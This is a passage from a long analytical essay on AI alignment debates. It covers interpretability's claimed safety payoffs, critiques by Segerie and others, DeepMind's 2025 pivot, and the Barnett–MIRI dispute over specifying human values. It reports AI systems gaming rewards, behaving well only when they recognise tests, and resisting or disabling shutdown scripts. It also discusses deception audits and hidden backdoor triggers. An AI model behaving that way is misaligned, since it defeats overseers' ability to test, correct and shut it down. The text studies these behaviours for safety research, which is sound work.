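A circuit is a group of connected parts that together carry out a task. The small language model GPT-2 completes "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In 2022 researchers traced this preference for "Mary" over "John" to more than two dozen attention heads, components that move information from one word to another. They did not explain why the model considers those two names at all.

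Activation steering changes a model's behavior without explaining it. Researchers run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect and subtract one list of activations from the other. If three neurons have activations of 2, 5 and 1 on a polite prompt and 2, 1 and 1 on a rude one, the difference, called a steering vector, is 0, 4, 0. Adding this vector to the activations as the model runs should make it more polite, and subtracting it should make it ruder. Real steering vectors have thousands of numbers. Researchers can use them without knowing what the rest of the network does.

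### Nineteen reasons to do it

*A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022), which Nanda wrote while he worked at Anthropic, lists 19 arguments he had heard for why the research would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. He warned that his thoughts were scattered and at an early stage. Some of the payoffs require far more understanding of models than others.

| Payoff | What researchers would have to achieve | Strength |
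|---|---|---|
| Audit a finished system and release it only if it is safe | Enough understanding to be confident that they missed nothing dangerous | Strong |
| Put an interpretability tool into the training objective | A tool that the system cannot learn to fool, or, less ambitiously, one that is costly to fool | Strong or middling |
| Learn what a system knows without ever letting it act ("microscope AI") | Reading new knowledge from the network itself | Strong |
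| Audit for deception | Some sign of deception, perhaps from inspecting random parts | Modest for finding it, strong for ruling it out |
| Show that a feared danger is real | One convincing example | Modest |
| Help other alignment research along | A partial explanation of why a model gave a bad answer | Modest |

Of the promised benefits, detecting deception most needs to be split in two. People who say that interpretability "can detect deception" may mean that a tool can expose some deceptive systems, or that a system that passes its audit is very unlikely to be deceptive. If 100 of every 1,000 systems are deceptive and a tool exposes 60 of them with no false alarms, each exposure is valuable. But 40 of the 940 systems that pass are deceptive, so a clean result lowers the probability of deception only from 10% to about 4%. Lowering it to about 0.1% would require exposing 99 of the 100.

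A discussion group that Nanda ran rated help for other alignment research highest, auditing for deception second and auditing a finished system third, though its members disagreed most about the last. One reader objected that an audit changes little, because a company could release a safe system without one, and if it holds back a dangerous system, somebody else releases another. The same reader later thought this underestimated audits, because a company known to audit carefully gives its rivals less reason to race.

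The list doesn't commit Nanda to all 19 arguments, but the ambitious goal also appears in a more authoritative source. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, gives the field's aim as to "completely specify a neural network's computation", perhaps as explicitly as in a computer program. Critics who attacked complete reverse engineering were therefore not attacking a strawman.

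### Segerie's attack

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, began with Nanda's list and went through its arguments under their own headings. He argued generally that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it. If DeepMind announced that it had caught a model deceiving people, he wrote, it would most likely have done so by ordinary prompting.

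Segerie thought auditing for deception was out of reach. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, had described eight levels of transparency, and Segerie judged that the field had reached the second, while only the seventh and eighth offer ways to deal with deception. He also borrowed Hubinger's point that a deceptive system may not be planning any deception when researchers inspect it. A robot that cleans a factory has no plan for what to do if it wakes up in a jungle. Similarly, a system that would seize power if it could may have no plan to do so while it has no chance.

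Segerie also objected to enumerative safety, the hope of listing every feature in a model and checking the list for dangerous ones. A feature that responds to guns may belong to a harmless system that is good at spotting guns. Dangerous abilities, such as hacking or manipulating people, come from many ordinary features working together, and removing those features would ruin the system.

He said that he had erred in the essay towards claims that were too strong so that readers would argue with them, and that some of the ideas he criticised had no supporters. Criticising a hypothetical view is not strawmanning, but readers can't tell from his general warning which ideas those were.

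Someone in the discussion accused Segerie of attacking strawmen, citing his remark that he couldn't see how looking at random bits of a model would help with deception. But that idea comes from Nanda's longlist, which says that auditing for deception is plausibly possible "with just the ability to look at random bits of the model". Nanda offered this as a hope in case interpretability turned out harder than he expected, so Segerie may have picked a weak argument, but he did not make it up.

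Segerie overreached elsewhere. Rohin Shah, who worked at DeepMind, noticed that two of Segerie's objections apply to every method of building aligned systems: that the method might also help people build more powerful AI, and that a system trained against a safety tool partly learns to fool it. Shah suggested that Segerie should have called the essay "against almost every theory of impact of alignment".

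### Can anyone justify a breakthrough in advance?

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, objected to the kind of reasoning in the essay. He wrote that big breakthroughs open up possibilities that are hard to imagine beforehand. Nobody could have described the uses of electricity before anyone knew what it was, and Galileo would have struggled to explain what astronomy was good for.

This is true, but Segerie replied that the argument proves too much, since it would defend nearly anything. The forecast auditors, the invented group from earlier, could say the same about their forecasts, and so could a group that reads an AI's intentions from the colour of its computer's casing. The argument also relies on remembered successes. People recall Galileo but not the curious people whose work led nowhere, so the examples don't show how often unguided curiosity succeeds.

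Other people could also look through a telescope and check what Galileo reported about the sky, whether or not it was useful. Ngo's argument can justify research whose uses are unknown, but researchers still need to make discoveries that others can check. Lakatos asked for no more than this when he asked whether a programme predicts new facts.

Ngo also made an argument that could not be used to defend just any agenda. He called interpretability the best bet for a principled understanding of how deep learning works. One commenter disputed this, arguing that mathematical theories of deep learning pursue the same understanding more directly. Ngo answered by pointing to results, saying that interpretability had already uncovered important phenomena such as superposition.

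*Against blanket arguments against interpretability* also replied to *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, on narrower ground. It concedes that understanding AI systems completely, down to the neurons, is "neither likely nor desirable". It answers the claim that interpretability can't help with only plausible stories of how it could, and gives none of them a probability above 50%. In one story, deception is a large-scale behaviour that researchers can study separately from the small-scale machinery, just as an engineer can calculate whether a bridge will stand without tracking the crystals in its steel. Such a story refutes the view that interpretability is hopeless, but it doesn't show that interpretability deserves more researchers than the alternatives, which was the question Segerie cared about.

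Nanda later wrote that he largely agreed with the replies by Ngo and Shah, but Ngo and Shah defended different things. Ngo wanted a principled understanding of deep learning. Shah said he wouldn't do basic research on interpretability if that were his goal. He was betting on new "affordances", meaning things people could do with a model that they couldn't do before, such as letting one AI system challenge another's internal reasoning in a debate. He also wanted researchers to apply interpretability to practical tasks, because someone who doesn't understand a model will fail at the task and find out. In 2023, a critic could therefore have attributed either position to Nanda.

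### How much is enough?

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought mechanistic interpretability would be useful only if it succeeded very ambitiously, with researchers able to explain almost any randomly chosen part of a model very well. He estimated that a full explanation of a model with a trillion weights would take at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages. Existing explanations covered carefully selected parts, and even these explanations performed worse than far smaller models. He was more hopeful about methods that start from a model's overall behaviour and don't try to account for every part.

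Researchers can measure how much an explanation covers. They first disable part of a model and see how much worse it predicts the next word. Then they put a simple program that follows their explanation in its place:

share explained = (loss when disabled − loss with the explanation) ÷ (loss when disabled − normal loss)

The loss is the model's prediction error. If it is normally 2, rises to 4 when researchers disable the part of the model being explained, and falls to 2.5 when they substitute the explanation for that part, the explanation accounts for 1.5 of the 2-point increase, or 75%.

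The unexplained 25% could include the abilities that matter most. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue between researchers, a sceptic points out that GPT-2, a small and dated model, is already most of the way to GPT-4 on this scale. By a rough estimate in the dialogue, an explanation that covers less than 98% of GPT-4 misses whatever makes GPT-4 better than GPT-3.5. It could describe grammar and common phrases very well and leave out everything that might be dangerous. The sceptic therefore wanted about 99%. The best example available was a single attention head in GPT-2 that stops the model from repeating words. Researchers could explain 77% of it, or 30% to 40% with a more specific account.

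The other side doubted that safety requires 99%, because large models may differ from small ones in a few crucial places, and explaining those would be useful even if the rest stayed obscure. But the same speaker agreed that enumerative safety, which means ruling out deception by listing a model's features, would need something like 99.9%. So by the time of this dialogue, a defender had already conceded that this goal required far more precision than researchers had achieved. The two sides still disagreed about whether partial understanding is worth having.

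### What sparse autoencoders did and didn't do

SAEs were the best reason to think that the gap might close, and they worked well enough to partly change Segerie's mind. In a later review of his essay, he gave his own claims rough probabilities. He now thought he had been too confident that nobody could list a model's features, and wrong to fear that useful interpretability research would be too dangerous to publish. He kept his doubts about safety. The SAEs he discussed reproduced only 65% of the variation in a model's activations. If someone plants in a model a harmful behaviour that only a secret trigger sets off, an SAE trained on text without the trigger will not reveal it.

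Nanda's team at DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and made predictions that could fail. One was that a detector built from a few understandable SAE features would work better on unfamiliar kinds of text than one built on raw activations. This was largely false. SAEs also did poorly at removing specific knowledge from a model. Larger SAEs kept finding concepts that smaller ones had missed, and the error in copying activations showed no sign of going away. The team could improve the scores it used to judge SAEs, such as how faithfully they copy activations for a given number of features, but it couldn't say what a better score was good for. This resembles Lakatos's complaint that Carnap made steady progress on problems his own method had created.

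SAEs were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for. Researchers used them to find features that represent whether a model knows anything about a person or place. Strengthening these features could make the model invent facts about people it didn't know, or say "I don't know" to easy questions. Researchers at OpenAI examined a version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat for rewards. It scored 0% on their main test of misalignment, yet a feature they associated with a toxic persona was more active in it than in the original model. This weakly supports the hope that interpretability can reveal what a behavioural test misses. The DeepMind team cut back its SAE work. It judged that SAEs are a strong tool for discovery, but that researchers who already know what they are looking for do better to collect examples of it.

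Proponents were also becoming more open about the gaps. In January, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) set out the field's unsolved problems. Nanda, researchers from Anthropic, and Stephen Casper, who had led the critical survey of RLHF, helped write it. In May Nanda published "Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI". He still held that interpretability might help to find deception, but no longer claimed that it could rule deception out. A reader of Segerie's essay suggested that Segerie link to the post from the section on deception.

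### The pivot of December 2025

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) announced the DeepMind team's change of goal, which Nanda presented the next day in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. One reason the team gave was disappointment with its own progress and other people's. The team also thought that AI had changed. Models now reason at length, use tools and act over many steps, and most existing interpretability techniques struggle with such behaviour. Models had also begun to do things that safety researchers used to discuss only in theory, such as cheating on tasks or behaving differently during tests.

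The team's favourite example came from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests, and the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. The model had become good at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic made a steering vector for this test awareness and subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. Researchers had put enormous effort into SAEs, partly in the hope of finding cleaner vectors, but the vector that worked best came from a single pair of contrasting prompts.

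The 8% is hard to interpret because the vector might contain something related to misbehaviour as well as test awareness, and so could have caused some of the bad conduct it seemed to uncover. The DeepMind team raised this possibility and thought it unlikely. But several other vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it misbehave, and Lindsey's team had to run more experiments to understand why. If someone chose the vector because it produced more misbehaviour, the result would reflect that choice. Lindsey's team also began without a task in mind. It wondered what would happen if it steered the model towards thinking that it was in real use, so the episode is weak support for choosing the task first.

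The new approach centers on choosing the task. The team picks a "North Star", a goal on the way to safe advanced AI, such as stopping future models from behaving differently under test. Since future models don't exist yet, it then picks a proxy task that can be measured on today's models and should track the goal. A proxy is good if success on it would make the researchers believe they are closer to the goal. In one example, researchers train a model to have a hidden goal, and colleagues who don't know the goal try to find it. The team admits this test is flawed because the colleagues also received a set of documents, a few of them obviously suspicious, so a clever search could find the answer. The team advises people who explore without a task to set a time limit, ideally two weeks, and to drop the project if they can't find a task that confirms what they learned.

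The team also recommends trying the simplest method first, even if it ignores the inside of the network. In one experiment, DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. The researchers read the reasoning that the model had written out and concluded that it was confused by conflicting instructions. They added a sentence to the prompt saying that shutdown took priority, and it complied every time. (Another research group later found that some OpenAI coding models occasionally still resisted.)

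### The case for full understanding

Some researchers kept the aim of fully understanding how networks work. Leo Gao of OpenAI, writing in a personal capacity, replied within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) with two reasons to keep it. He argued that when two explanations predict the same outward behaviour, as with a system that may or may not be scheming, only looking inside the system can show which is right. He also argued that a safety method is more likely to keep working with new kinds of AI if people know why it works. He compared methods without such understanding to fixing a program by switching settings on and off until the fault disappears.

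Gao also reported progress. The circuit that picks "Mary" had over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, and it left out a whole class of other components. His team could now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and often understood the whole circuit after a day's work. But his team had trained new models to be easy to interpret, while the 2022 circuit came from a model that wasn't built for that. Gao acknowledged that this makes the comparison harder, and guessed that researchers could extend his methods to existing models.

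He acknowledged that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest measures anyone has devised, so researchers have to use weaker ones. He took this as a sign that the field has a clear direction in which to improve. It also means that, for now, researchers can distinguish a little progress towards full understanding from none only by using a measure that proponents already consider too lenient.

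A commenter asked what "full understanding" means and tried out answers on Gao's behalf:

1. A particular person can answer any question about the system. The commenter thought this impossible, because an AI system takes in much of the detail of the world and nobody can hold all of that in mind.
2. A person can answer any one question, given plenty of time. This is no easier, because the person must still show that nothing hidden elsewhere in the network spoils the answer.
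3. A person can give an answer that is well supported, though not certain. The commenter had once been more hopeful about this, but networks get in the way. When researchers disable one part, for instance, others may compensate, so the experiment doesn't show what the part did.

The commenter added that somebody who has retreated as far as the last answer has no obvious reason to call the work ambitious. These retreats were the commenter's suggestions, not Gao's, and the same comment supported most of the research Gao favours as part of a wider portfolio. Still, Gao had conceded that he has no watertight definition of full understanding, which leaves him open to the commenter's question. If he accepts the last answer, he agrees with Nanda's team about how much people can understand and disagrees mainly about how to measure progress. Gao wants stricter tests of whether an explanation is faithful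 to the network, while the DeepMind team wants to judge ambitious work like everything else, by what people can do with it.

Work on the ambitious goal continued in 2026, and in June its supporters published a retrospective on a workshop that applied statistical physics to it. Even very small models are difficult to interpret. AlgZoo, published in January, presents uninterpreted models with fewer than 1,500 weights each, while GPT-2's smallest version has more than 100 million.

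### Was the pivot a retreat?

The DeepMind team retreated openly, so this was not a motte-and-bailey. It said that complete reverse engineering had been its goal, that it was giving the goal up, and which of its predictions had failed. To the question of whether it was just giving up, it answered "Maybe?" and conceded that in a technical sense it was. One long-standing critic of the field thanked Nanda because "most people pivot quietly". Lakatos asked for this openness from scientists whose programmes were degenerating.

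The announcement also confirms that the team was seriously trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, so critics who objected to that goal before 2025 were not attacking a strawman, at least in this team's case. Segerie's objections to listing every feature applied to a goal that researchers really held. They no longer apply to Nanda's team, which has replaced that goal, but they are still relevant to Gao.

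Ngo objected to the pivot from the other side. In a comment on the announcement, he repeated his point about breakthroughs, this time using Newton and Darwin as examples, and complained that much of the field seemed to have given up on fundamental progress. Shah replied that modest methods can reduce risk a great deal without anyone understanding intelligence from first principles. Nanda's team had already acknowledged that curiosity may produce the most important insights, but argued that researchers are drawn to curiosity-driven work anyway and that it is hard to tell which ideas deserve years of persistence.

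The new position is harder to refute than the old one. The team now counts as interpretability anything that involves understanding a model or working with its internals, so prompting counts if it explains the model's behaviour, and steering counts even if it explains nothing. If an SAE fails on a proxy task, the team tries steering, and if that fails, a prompt. Each project can fail, since it has a task and a time limit, but the agenda as a whole has no such test. The shutdown experiment helped people understand Gemini but gave no support to the idea that looking inside networks is worthwhile.

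The DeepMind team does make one comparative claim that could fail, which is that interpretability researchers have an advantage on certain problems because they know how to work with a model's internals. Others could check this by counting, over a year or two of proxy tasks, how often methods that use the internals beat prompting and further training. The Sonnet 4.5 case would count in the claim's favour, because realistic tests that the model can't recognise are very hard to write. It wouldn't quite refute Segerie's claim that people can do better without interpretability, because the DeepMind team classes the steering in that case as use of a model's internals and not as interpretability.

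*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* defends the field with practical gains of another kind, such as better language model designs that researchers developed after finding attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. These gains count against the charge that interpretability has produced nothing useful. But they make AI more capable, and they are not evidence that interpretability can help with deception.

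One strong claim had not reached its deadline as of October 2026. In April 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, set the goal that interpretability should reliably detect most problems in AI models by 2027. Most agendas don't offer a dated goal, but this one can't yet serve as a failure condition, because a critic and Anthropic could look at the same audit and disagree about whether it had "reliably" detected "most" problems. Anthropic could fix that by planting known problems in a set of models and stating in advance how many its researchers must find, and with how many false alarms. It would also have to say whether a steering vector that nobody fully understands counts as interpretability.

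## Did MIRI claim that human values would be hard to specify, and did GPT-4 refute it?

Nanda's team announced which goal it was giving up, so nobody had to argue about whether it had ever held that goal. But MIRI's researchers deny ever holding the view that critics consider refuted. In October 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March, should make MIRI's researchers think alignment is easier than they once thought. Yudkowsky replied, as did his MIRI colleagues Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger. Much of the argument is about what old essays, talks and papers meant.

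### The burning building

The oldest text that both sides discuss at length is Yudkowsky's parable *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). A person in a wheelchair, whose mother is trapped in a burning building, owns an Outcome Pump, a device that keeps resetting time until a chosen outcome happens. It doesn't accept English, so the user shows it a photo of the mother and makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body far into the air, which makes a reset very unlikely. If the user rules out explosions, she falls from an upstairs window and breaks her neck.

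The list of exceptions keeps growing because people care about the mother's life, her health, her state of mind and, to a lesser degree, the family dog. "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality," Yudkowsky writes. He also puts this in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something. A program that reproduced all of one person's judgements would be finite but not short.

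### What Barnett argued

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) argued that MIRI had treated value identification, or value specification, as a hard and important problem, and that GPT-4 was on the way to solving it. He used these terms for the problem of writing into a computer an explicit function that judges outcomes about as well as ordinary people do. People can describe an outcome to GPT-4, ask whether it is good, and usually get a sensible answer. GPT-4 also tends to do what users mean rather than what they literally say. He concluded that MIRI's researchers should become somewhat more optimistic.

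Readers of the dispute need to keep three claims apart:

- Understanding: an advanced AI will know what people value.
- Specification: people can obtain an explicit function that they can consult about how good an outcome is.
- Motivation: the AI will act on those values.

Barnett's argument is about specifying human values in a function that people can consult. An AI might understand human values but lie about them or say nothing, which would make its knowledge useless for this purpose. GPT-4, however, answers when people ask. Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, and he agreed that someone would still have to build an AI that pursues whatever the function recommends.

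### The texts both sides quote

Barnett took his definition from Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky explained ideas about alignment. One page describes value identification as "pinpointing valuable outcomes to an advanced agent and distinguishing them from non-valuable outcomes", and names the complexity of human values as a central difficulty. Another page, on fully updated deference, calls for a function that takes a physical description of the universe and returns "our true intended notion of value V in all its glory". That page, which Barnett assumed Yudkowsky wrote, says that such a function "probably solves the whole problem" and that, as of 2017, every formal proposal for learning V had failed immediately.

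Barnett also cited a 2017 talk in which Soares discussed the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI, and explained that Mickey's objective left out other things he cared about. Soares also said that the critical work was mostly in designing a good process for learning values and in connecting the AI's decisions to the result of that process. Barnett took this to mean that MIRI saw two hard problems, specification and motivation.

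All three claims appear close together in MIRI's 2017 technical agenda. MIRI's researchers wrote that making a system smart enough to work out its operators' goals is not sufficient, because its designers must also build it to pursue them. They compared this to people who know that evolution "intended" sex for reproduction and use contraceptives anyway. They called it "implausible if not impossible" to state the operators' full intentions in machine-readable form, even for simple tasks. But they thought a system might learn values from examples, as programs learn to recognise cats even though nobody could describe a cat in code.

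This passage is better evidence than the parable because it states a position directly in a document that sets out MIRI's research. It supports Barnett's claim that MIRI considered specification difficult. It also shows that MIRI distinguished understanding from motivation years before GPT-4, and that it hoped to solve specification by learning, which is how GPT-4 acquired its moral judgements.

### Three replies from MIRI

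Yudkowsky wrote in the discussion of Barnett's post that at no time since 1996 had he expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He thinks the hard part is shaping an AI's preferences. He argued that the complexity of human values matters because all of it has to get into those preferences, which leaves more to get wrong. He compared progress on prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would need bearings but can't be built for other reasons.

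Barnett answered that he had never said MIRI expected AI to misunderstand people. He suspected that Yudkowsky was replying to a composite of everyone who had made cruder arguments in the past. His post supports this, since he calls that version a strawman of MIRI there. But one reader who disagreed with Barnett admitted to missing the part about GPT-4's willingness to answer until rereading the post.

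Soares tried to state Barnett's argument himself. His first attempt turned into the claim about understanding, so he dropped it. His second was that he had once expected human values to be hard to extract from data, and GPT-4 had shown that they were not. Barnett said this came closest. Soares then objected that the hard part of specification is picking out concepts that still lead to good results when a very powerful system optimises for them. It was never about ordinary dilemmas, such as what to do when a woman in labour needs a lift and the car has a flat tyre. He doubted that people can pick out such concepts directly either.

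His own best guess was that designers should specify the AI's target indirectly, as whatever people would want after careful reflection. He thought GPT-4's successors would be poor substitutes for those people, because small errors in how they model human reflection could grow into large errors in the target. He also estimated that choosing a target makes up less than 20% of the alignment problem.

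Bensinger went through the quotations and noted that the Arbital page on value identification is a three-sentence stub and that he found no use of the term on MIRI's website. He said that in 2014 MIRI had reluctantly chosen "value specification" as jargon for whatever remains of alignment once an AI can reliably maximise something simple, such as the amount of diamond in the world. MIRI considered this a "smallish but nontrivial" part of alignment. Bensinger also asked what consulting an AI about human values adds when the system could already consult a human. Barnett replied that he thought it much more valuable to have the function in a computer, and quoted the Arbital passage about solving "the whole problem".

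### Is human-level judgement good enough?

Barnett accepted one reader's summary of the disagreement: Yudkowsky says that human values are too complex for an AI to acquire by luck, and Barnett replies that a very short piece of code can now point to them by calling GPT and asking what is good. Another reader objected that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is also short, and nobody thinks that it solves part of alignment. A third reader defended Barnett, arguing that a stranger on the phone is slow and lacks context, whereas developers could build a language model into the AI so that the model shares the AI's knowledge.

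Barnett thought it unreasonable to require the function to be better than human level, and inconsistent with Yudkowsky's essay, which refers to capturing the judgements "you would make". That is a fair reading of the sentence. But Yudkowsky also wrote in the same essay that a more intelligent genie would do something "neither you nor I would think of", so the function has to give the right answer about plans that no person has considered.

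A made-up example shows why this matters. Suppose a function sorts plans into good and bad, and is right about 99.9% of the good plans and 99.9% of the bad ones. An AI searches a million plans, of which 1,000 are good. The function approves 999 of the good plans, but it also approves 0.1% of the 999,000 bad ones, which is another 999. If the AI picks an approved plan at random, it picks a bad one half the time. If it searches a billion plans and only 1,000 are good, about 99.9% of the approved plans are bad. Someone who tested the function on a few everyday plans would hardly ever see it fail.

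Real errors wouldn't be spread so evenly, and designers could limit the search or have people check the chosen plan. Still, the calculation shows that GPT-4 can be nearly as good a judge as a person without its judgments being safe for a powerful system to optimise. The RLHF agents that exploited their reward models had the same problem on a small scale.

### A summary that went wrong twice

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly AI newsletter, posted a draft of his summary under Barnett's post. It described Barnett as arguing that GPT-4's common-sense morality should make people think alignment is easier, and that MIRI's side is being dense. Mowshowitz agreed that GPT-4 was some evidence that alignment is easier, but thought it had learned which answers people reward, which would stop being good enough under much stronger optimisation.

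A reader told Mowshowitz that he had misunderstood Barnett, and quoted Barnett's distinction between a function that people can consult and an AI that merely understands human values. The reader then restated "actual Barnett" as the view that human values are fairly simple to specify and that GPT-4 knows them. This restatement loses the distinction, because knowing human values is the same as understanding them. Someone else reasonably asked which part of Barnett's subtle claim Mowshowitz had failed to address. Mowshowitz's summary was too coarse, but his objection concerned whether the function would hold up under pressure, so it applied to Barnett's real argument as well.

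Barnett began the post with a note saying that he was not accusing MIRI of thinking AIs wouldn't understand human values, and that if readers remembered only one thing, it should be this. A year later he wrote that his language had been careless. He restated his main idea as a claim that around 2015 many people, particularly on the forum LessWrong, believed designers would give an AI a fixed goal and it would pursue that goal literally, with terrible results. Current language models usually don't behave like that. He acknowledged that this restatement differed from the original post. The restated version is also a separate historical claim, because quotations from MIRI's papers can't show what was common on a forum.

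### The note on the old essay

In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note above the 2007 essay, saying that people were misrepresenting it as proof that he had expected superintelligences to misunderstand human values. He said the essay's point was how complex those values are, which matters for what an AI must be made to want, and that its example was not about an AI.

The note is right that the Outcome Pump has no mind and so can't misunderstand anyone. But it doesn't answer Barnett, whose post mentions the essay only in passing and rejects the reading that the note complains about. Later that year Yudkowsky went further, suggesting that human values might take, say, 13,333 bits to state, and that the essay left open whether getting them into an AI's preferences was as easy as having people answer 13,333 yes-or-no questions. But the essay ends by calling the Open-Source Wish Project, whose members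 try to word wishes carefully enough to be safe, "futile". So it surely claims that writing out human values by hand is hard, though it may not claim that learning them is.

### What the record supports

| Claim | What MIRI's people wrote up to 2017 | What GPT-4 adds |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | A superintelligence will understand human values, but that is not enough | It agrees with this, though the understanding came earlier than they expected |
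| Specification | Writing values out by hand is hopeless, and learning them is an unsolved problem | A model can learn everyday moral judgements, and people can consult it |
| Motivation | An AI will not act on human values unless its designers build it to | It usually does what users mean, but it is far weaker than the systems MIRI fears |

Barnett is right that MIRI's researchers called specification hard, and GPT-4 is evidence that the everyday part of it is easier than their examples suggest. It doesn't refute them, because they never said a system couldn't learn everyday judgements, and the function on the Arbital page would have to do far more than a chatbot that answers questions about right and wrong. The evidence on motivation is disputed. One commenter who shares MIRI's view granted that current models care about people's preferences, but said the question had always been whether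 powerful ones would do so robustly. He would change his mind somewhat if developers could make models that users can't trick, without adding filters.

MIRI's record is weakest on timing. Another commenter in the same discussion argued that Yudkowsky had expected AIs not to grasp human concepts until about the time they became superintelligent. In 2010, Yudkowsky had answered "Well said" to a comment that controlling the Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence. Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted such good language skills so early, but denied that they had ever considered language the hard part of alignment. The timing still matters because if a system understands people before it is dangerous, developers can try to train it to act on that understanding while they can still correct it.

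Yudkowsky did change his estimate, though mostly in the other direction. He called the success of deep learning a huge update against alignment, because nobody can see how the networks work, and the central role of language models a small update in favour. Barnett can fairly claim the small update. (Whether anything could count against MIRI's forecast of catastrophe is a separate question.)

### Can anyone check "we never claimed that"?

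Yudkowsky wrote that when MIRI discusses these matters, it is "always in every instance" talking about preferences and not predictions. One clear counterexample would refute this, but supporting quotations can't prove it, because the claim covers decades of essays, talks and conversations, many of them unrecorded. He wished somebody had archived the conversations so he could search them. Bensinger vouched for him based on their ten years of working together, which is evidence, but Bensinger had also written some of the disputed texts.

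Memories of what was claimed are unreliable on both sides. A reviewer of Barnett's post remembered that in 2007 "we" thought it impossible to extract approximate human values safely in a convenient form. Another argued that someone who read the old essays in 2024 knows what they say better than someone who read them in 2008, even if that person wrote them. That seems right about the wording, but the author may still know better which argument a parable was meant to support.

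Claims made through parables are harder to check because their premises are unstated. Barnett said that Yudkowsky's parable was not wrong, but that he had to guess its role in MIRI's larger argument. A proponent who wants to say "we never claimed that" would do better to cite a canonical statement, meaning a text that proponents accept as saying what the agenda claims, and say "this is what we claimed in 2017", so that anyone can check.

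### How to establish what an agenda once claimed

A critic first needs a dated quotation with the sentences around it. Barnett quoted Soares's claim, in a 2016 paper on value learning, that "safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task". Bensinger supplied the context, without which this sounds like a prediction that GPT-4 refuted. Soares was discussing an AI whose designers have written a tool to find carbon atoms in its model of the world, so that it can make diamonds. If the AI then switches to a theory of protons, neutrons and electrons, the tool finds no carbon and the AI loses its goal. A tool that finds human preferences inside the AI's model of a person could break in the same way, and GPT-4's good answers don't show whether it would.

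Barnett also used Bensinger's 2013 essay "The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care", whose title is now shorthand for MIRI's view. The essay is poor evidence of what MIRI officially held, because Bensinger wrote it before he worked there and says that parts of it are false or confusing. It does show that someone was separating understanding from motivation in 2013.

Critics can then look for readers who interpreted the text before anyone had a reason to take sides. Rational Animations' *The hidden complexity of wishes* (2023), a video of the parable, came out eight days before Barnett's post. An abstract gives its lesson as "why specifying our values to a powerful optimizer is far harder than it seems". So at least some sympathetic readers thought the essay was about specification. This is modest evidence, since the video came out 16 years after the essay and someone may have written the abstract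 even later. Comments from 2007, when the essay was published, would be better evidence.

In the discussion of the essay, one reader laid out two arguments that use the complexity of human values. The first is that complexity makes an AI unlikely to acquire those values by chance, and the second is that it makes them laborious to point to. GPT-4 counts against only the second argument. Another reader noticed that the first barely needs complexity, because even a goal that takes just 100 bits to state would turn up by chance less than once in 10³⁰ tries.

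Soares explains MIRI's long emphasis on complexity by saying that newcomers tend to think first of describing goodness to a computer, so he began by showing them how badly that goes. This explanation fits the examples of the burning building and the broom, and GPT-4 doesn't make the simple goals in them any safer. But MIRI also listed value learning as an open problem in its technical agenda, and Soares wrote a paper on it, which researchers don't usually do for a point that only beginners need.

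## What can a critic do when no text states the agenda?

Barnett could quote MIRI's papers to its researchers. Many alignment agendas have no such papers, so a critic has to work out what an agenda claims before judging it, and may unintentionally produce a version that is easier to criticize. At least three times between 2022 and 2025, people who wanted to assess an agenda first wrote it down themselves.

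### Why the statement is missing

Alignment researchers publish much of their work as forum posts. A post can add one small idea to an earlier one and get comments the same day, but nobody has to go back and mark which ideas are still valid. After a few years, a newcomer finds a long series of posts, some of which the author no longer believes.

Often the author couldn't write a definitive account anyway, because the ideas are still changing or the group never agreed on them. Researchers at Russell's centre disagreed about assistance games. The much smaller group behind shard theory, a 2022 account of how people and AI agents acquire values, disagreed about whether the brain's reward system can respond to what a person believes about the world. Alex Turner, who developed shard theory with Quintin Pope, later said he had burned out while writing about it, before he got past the introductory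 material. People kept telling him that everyone already knew this or that they had invented it themselves, and he felt that many of his intuitions weren't getting across. He decided to run experiments instead.

Some of what a group knows may also be hard to put into words. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, called this tacit knowledge. Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but can't say how they do it. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of gas laser developed in Canada. He found that nobody built a working one from written instructions alone. The scientists who succeeded had all been in contact with people who had already built one, though others with such contact still failed. Even the builders didn't know everything that mattered. One electrical lead had to be short, and people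 who copied the layout of a working laser got this right before anyone knew it was important.

Alignment researchers make similar appeals. John Wentworth, whose agenda is one of the three cases below, has said that people see the need for a theory of abstraction only after a long time trying and failing to solve certain problems themselves. Collins's study makes this believable up to a point. But anyone could see whether a copied laser produced a beam, so outsiders didn't have to take the builders' skill on trust. The builders could also say what their laser did. A researcher's sense of which problems to work on may be tacit, but the researcher should still say what the work is supposed to achieve.

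### Shard theory in nine theses

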